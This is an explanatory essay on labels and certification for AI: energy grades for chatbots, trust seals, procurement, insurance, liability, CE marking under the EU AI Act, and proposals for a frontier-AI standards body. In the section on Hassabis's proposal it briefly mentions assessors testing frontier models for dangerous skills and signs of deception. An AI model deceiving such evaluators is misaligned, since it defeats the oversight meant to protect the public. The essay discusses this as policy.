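*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* reports an experiment in which 365 British adults recruited online chose between two fictional chatbots. All saw that one chatbot had five stars out of five for performance and the other had three. About half (173) also saw each chatbot's energy grade on the EU's A to G scale, which was F for the stronger chatbot and B for the weaker one.

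Without the energy grades, 9 of 192 people (4.7%) chose the weaker chatbot, compared with 68 of 173 (39.3%) with them. The odds of choosing it (the number who did divided by the number who did not) rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The paper's estimate, adjusted for people's attitudes to the environment, is that disclosure multiplied the odds by 12.9 (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.2). The "twelvefold" figure describes the odds; the share of people choosing the weaker chatbot rose only about eightfold, and most people still picked the one graded F. If the weaker chatbot used a fifth as much energy per query, a shift of this size would cut average energy use by about 29%.

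Both chatbots secretly ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Yet among people who saw the energy grades, those who chose the efficient chatbot, which was presented as weaker, were less satisfied (a median score of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The paper calls this a placebo effect, in which people perceived the answers as worse because they expected them to be. But participants picked their own chatbot, so those who picked the efficient one may instead have been harder to please. Assigning the chatbots at random could separate the two explanations.

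An energy label may save little if users who choose a more efficient model are disappointed and switch back. A label body could reduce this risk by setting a quality requirement and stating next to the energy grade that the model meets it. Users could also cancel out the saving by asking more questions of a model they consider green. The experiment found no sign of this, but it was too small to detect a modest increase.

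The participants also had an unusually clear choice between two options shown side by side, with grades four classes apart, and they had nothing at stake. Many real services choose the model automatically, so their users would have no chance to use the label.

### When more trust is a gain

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) studied a label for trustworthiness rather than energy. The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss residents, a sample that matched the census by age and sex. Each survey participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as planning a route, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated their trust in each AI system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100, then rated both again after learning that the system had earned a label.

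| | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

Even with a label, people trusted high-stakes uses less than they trusted low-stakes uses without one. The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and raised their second rating to match.

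The label in the study was the Digital Trust Label, from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation. Of its 35 criteria, 20 concern security and data protection, and the rest concern reliability and fair treatment. Interviewees noticed that the label doesn't measure how often an AI system is right, and some warned that this could lead to "blind trust". For example, a patient might rely more on a diagnostic tool because it encrypts data, even though encryption doesn't make its diagnoses more accurate. The criteria can also differ from what readers assume. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction".

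The trust a label adds is useful only if the labelled systems deserve it. Suppose there are 80 sound AI tools and 20 faulty ones, and a hospital adopts 50% of unlabelled tools and 60% of labelled ones. With no labels, it adopts 40 sound tools and 10 faulty ones. If all the sound tools and none of the faulty ones are labelled, it adopts 48 sound and 10 faulty. If all 100 are labelled, it adopts 48 sound and 12 faulty. If all 20 faulty tools but only 20 of the sound ones are labelled, it adopts 42 sound and 12 faulty, so two of the four additional tools are faulty.

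The last case is realistic, because sellers gain the most from a seal when buyers have reason to distrust them. In a 2011 paper, the economist Benjamin Edelman reported that websites carrying the privacy seal of TRUSTe, an American company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites in general. TRUSTe's seal would still have looked like a success in a survey of trust like the Swiss one if visitors found it reassuring.

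### What shoppers buy

People's stated intentions do not show whether they would notice a label while busy, pay more for a labelled product, or keep using it. Studies of actual purchases suggest that information has a smaller effect than surveys imply.

Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky ran two experiments on light bulbs, published in 2015. In the online one, information about running costs raised the share of people choosing efficient bulbs by about 12 percentage points. In the other, they gave similar information to shoppers in stores and found no clear effect on their purchases. Allcott and Richard Sweeney later worked with a large American retailer that sold water heaters by telephone. Telling callers about the energy savings of Energy Star models did not detectably raise sales, but a large customer rebate combined with a bonus for sales staff did.

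In a Norwegian field experiment published in 2013, shops displayed lifetime electricity costs and trained their staff to explain them. The tumble dryers they sold used about 5% less energy on average, but the fridge-freezers used no less. Both products already had the EU energy label, so the experiment measured the effect of further information, not of the label itself.

A simple mark can also distract people from better information. American refrigerators must carry a label showing their estimated running cost, and some also have the Energy Star logo. In a 2018 study of refrigerator purchases, Sébastien Houde found that the logo led some buyers to consider energy but seemed to stop others from reading the more precise cost figure. The logo's overall effect on energy use was therefore unclear.

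These studies are a reason to expect a smaller effect from an AI energy label than the twelvefold result suggests. An efficient water heater lowers its owner's bill, but a chatbot subscriber pays the same fee whichever model answers. However, the subscriber can act on a label more easily, because switching models takes one click and a water heater lasts for years. Labels may have more effect on organisations that buy AI for thousands of people, because such organisations can apply one requirement to every user.

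### Procurement, insurance and finance

Government purchasing helped establish Energy Star. The label began with computers in 1992, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met its requirements. Manufacturers had to qualify to sell to the government, and they had little reason to make a less efficient version for everyone else. Purchasing rules can also affect private demand. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that when Californian cities required LEED certification for their own buildings, more private developers in those cities sought it.

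The EU's 2014 procurement directive allows public buyers to require a label if its criteria are objectively verifiable and linked to what they are buying, but they must accept equivalent labels. An authority buying a chatbot could require a test for harmful responses on the version it will use. It could not require a label that also judged the developer's unrelated products, though it could ask bidders to meet that label's relevant criteria.

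Insurers can reward a label with a lower premium. In the 1890s, American fire insurers began paying for tests of electrical equipment, and the laboratory that did the work became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on appliances. Some insurers now want to avoid AI risks altogether, and since January 2026 standard American liability forms have included optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. But the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells AI insurance tied to audits against its own standard for AI agents.

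Suppose an uncertified agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $3 million claim, and a certified one has a 1% chance. The expected annual cost falls from $60,000 to $30,000, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $30,000, enough to pay for a $20,000 audit. But to confirm that certification halves the risk, the insurer would need about 2,300 policy-years of claims records for each kind of agent. Until it has them, it must set the discount by judgement. Insurance also does little about catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $10 million disaster from a $10 billion one.

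Lenders are most likely to use the data centre grades, which will be public and renewed every year. If a lender cut the interest rate on a €500 million loan by 0.1 percentage points for a centre in class B or better, the operator would save €500,000 a year. The flaws in PUE described earlier could then cost the operator money, since efficient new servers could push the centre out of class B and raise its interest rate.

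### Liability and deceptive claims

A label can count for or against a developer in court. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from products that are less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the seller presented the product, including its labelling. A voluntary label is therefore no defence in itself, and it could raise the level of safety a court expects. If a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes it defective.

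The body that issues a label can also be liable. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the shoes carried the magazine's seal and the publisher had allegedly not tested them properly. Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but it may also lead them to avoid the properties that are hardest to verify or to word their certificates so narrowly that buyers learn little.

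Regulators can also act against false claims. EU consumer law always treats displaying a trust mark without permission as an unfair practice. The EU's newer rules on environmental labels require independent certification, so a developer that tested its own closed model could have trouble showing its AI Energy Score stars to European consumers.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims by companies, including companies that award labels. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual rechecks of certified websites while telling the public that it rechecked them every year. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could likewise punish AI developers that break safety promises they made publicly.

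This route works best for precise claims. A regulator can disprove "this version refused at least 99% of requests in the published test" by repeating the test, but would struggle to disprove "we take safety seriously". Developers therefore have a reason to stay vague, as they do under California's SB 53, unless a label requires exact claims.

### CE marking under the EU AI Act

Manufacturers use the CE marking on toys and electrical goods to declare that a product meets the legal requirements for sale in the European Union; it is not a quality label. The AI Act extends the marking to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls the safety of medical devices.

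| | Voluntary ecolabel | CE marking of high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Sellers who want it | Every provider selling such a system in the EU |
| Level required | Well above the average product | The legal minimum |
| Who checks | An independent body | Often the provider itself |
| Sale without it | Legal | Illegal |

Every lawful high-risk system must carry the CE marking, so the marking cannot help a buyer choose between two such systems. Nor does it always show that an outside body has checked the system. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses conformity itself. It prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and applies the marking, which can be digital for software. Remote biometric identification needs an outside assessor unless the provider has fully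 applied the relevant European standards. AI that forms part of a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure.

Amendments to the Act postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A seller that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. General-purpose models have separate duties and do not carry the CE marking, so a CE-marked hiring tool may run on a model that has none.

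Even outside assessment can fail. The French company PIP sold CE-marked breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone until 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP hid the evidence before inspections it knew were coming. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent.

The AI Act leaves room for voluntary labels alongside the CE marking. In 2020 the European Commission suggested a voluntary label for AI that is not high-risk, but the final law only encourages codes of conduct for such systems. A label could also distinguish between high-risk systems that all meet the legal minimum, just as the energy label distinguishes between refrigerators that are all legal to sell.

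### An Energy Star for trustworthy AI

A 2024 proposal from the United States called for an Energy Star for trustworthy AI. Energy Star is an attractive model because it is voluntary, widely recognised and useful to government buyers. But it mostly certifies energy use, which a laboratory can measure, whereas "trustworthy" combines accuracy, privacy, fairness and security, so an AI label should require a pass on each.

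That year Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced a bill to have NIST, the government's standards institute, write voluntary guidelines for independent assessors of AI. Congress did not pass it before the session ended. The bill would have been a sensible first step, since a label is of little use until assessors agree on what to test.

### Hassabis's standards body

In a more ambitious proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create a standards body for the most advanced models. The body would be similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The new body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry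 would provide most of the money.

The body would first choose benchmarks. A model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. Assessors would test it for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception. They would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write their own secret tests. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the assessments had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

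A label would have to distinguish between the proposal's two kinds of threshold. Benchmark scores determine only which models need testing, and a later assessment determines whether those models pass. Hassabis expects "Frontier Lab" status to carry prestige, but a company would earn it by building a capable model, whether or not the model was safe. Buyers could easily mistake the status for a sign that the company's models are safe.

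Fortune (2026) reported that the review would last at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to" 30, which sets a maximum. Sixty trials of a simulated cyberattack would probably fit in that time, but a thorough search of a company's records might not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a related weakness in a framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. A short deadline therefore protects the public only if the evaluators have enough staff to meet it.

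Other company heads wanted different arrangements. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a release from the first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog.

### What has followed

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hoped to have a U.S.-led global AI watchdog running before the end of 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies planned to launch it by early 2027 under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google,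 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026, relaying a report by The Information). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

The planned body would not have the federal oversight that Hassabis proposed, because a draft executive order to provide it did not win enough support in the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the body would lack much of FINRA's power. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency approves its rules. Nobody has announced what powers the AI body would have, and a developer that disliked its verdict could presumably leave.

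On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a separate accord on advanced AI. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document is not legally binding, sets no detailed standards for the auditors and creates no government certification. Without common criteria, a company can keep its promise to hire an auditor regardless of what the auditor finds. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

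Other efforts are closer to writing such criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical requirements that outsiders can check. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles King Charles launched with AI companies on 4 December are not meant to shape regulation. Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, supports them.

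Australia plans to make its rules for advanced AI companies mandatory from the start. On 10 November its government announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on these companies. They would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said which companies the rules will cover or when they will start.

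### Objections to voluntary labels

Economists have a partial reply to the objection, often made by critics of voluntary labels, that only good performers apply. Suppose five services would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a free graded test. Once the best one publishes its score, buyers assume that the other four average 40, so the service with 70 gains by publishing too. This continues until only the worst service has no published score, and buyers can infer that its score is low. The process works only if testing is cheap and buyers notice which services have no grade. Neither is true of AI yet, so governments should make disclosure compulsory where a missing grade would matter most, as the EU has done for large data centres. Singapore launched a voluntary security label for internet-connected devices in 2020, then made the lowest level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers the next year.

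A second worry is that companies will do just enough to qualify and then stop. Houde found good evidence of this in a later study of American appliances, where manufacturers clustered their products right at the Energy Star requirement. But stopping at the threshold can still be an improvement. Suppose three chatbots block 60%, 80% and 95% of attempts at misuse, and all of them move to a threshold of 85%. The best one gets worse, but attackers who look for the weakest service now face one that blocks 85% of attempts instead of 60%. Higher grades would give the best developer a reason to stay at 95%. The harder problem is that the weakest developer may not seek the label at all.

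The plan for a Standards Authority has revived the complaint that incumbents write the criteria. Three of the largest developers are designing a body that would judge both them and their competitors. They could, for example, require controls that only a company hosting its own model can apply, which would exclude every downloadable model, including safe ones. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

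The companies have knowledge the drafters need, so excluding them would probably produce worse tests. The EU Ecolabel's procedure suggests a better remedy, which is to let companies comment in public but give others the final vote. Independent members should outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA, and should control the budget even if the industry pays. Auditors need the same independence, but under the accord each company chooses its own auditor.

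Small developers may also be unable to pay. A €50,000 assessment equals 5% of a company's revenue if it earns €1 million, but only 0.0005% if it earns €10 billion. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier thresholds, including those from start-ups and universities. That is reasonable for rare and expensive tests of catastrophic risk, but a small company's chatbot can still give a teenager dangerous advice. For ordinary harms, a label body should charge small companies less but apply the same criteria. It could also let a small company reuse the test results of the model its product is built on, and test only what it has changed.

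The most serious objection is that a voluntary mark cannot stop a dangerous product. Around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in October that voluntary commitments are not enough for AI systems with advanced cyber skills, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They called for an international body to set standards for containing such systems.

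They are right about the limits of a voluntary mark, since a developer that expects to fail can choose not to apply. But a voluntary scheme can prepare the way for a compulsory one by showing which tests work and what they cost before a law depends on them. That is a good reason to start with a voluntary mark only if the government has the power to make the test compulsory and says in advance what would lead it to do so. Under Hassabis's version, the compulsory stage would begin "once the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that. The companies' current plan has no compulsory stage.
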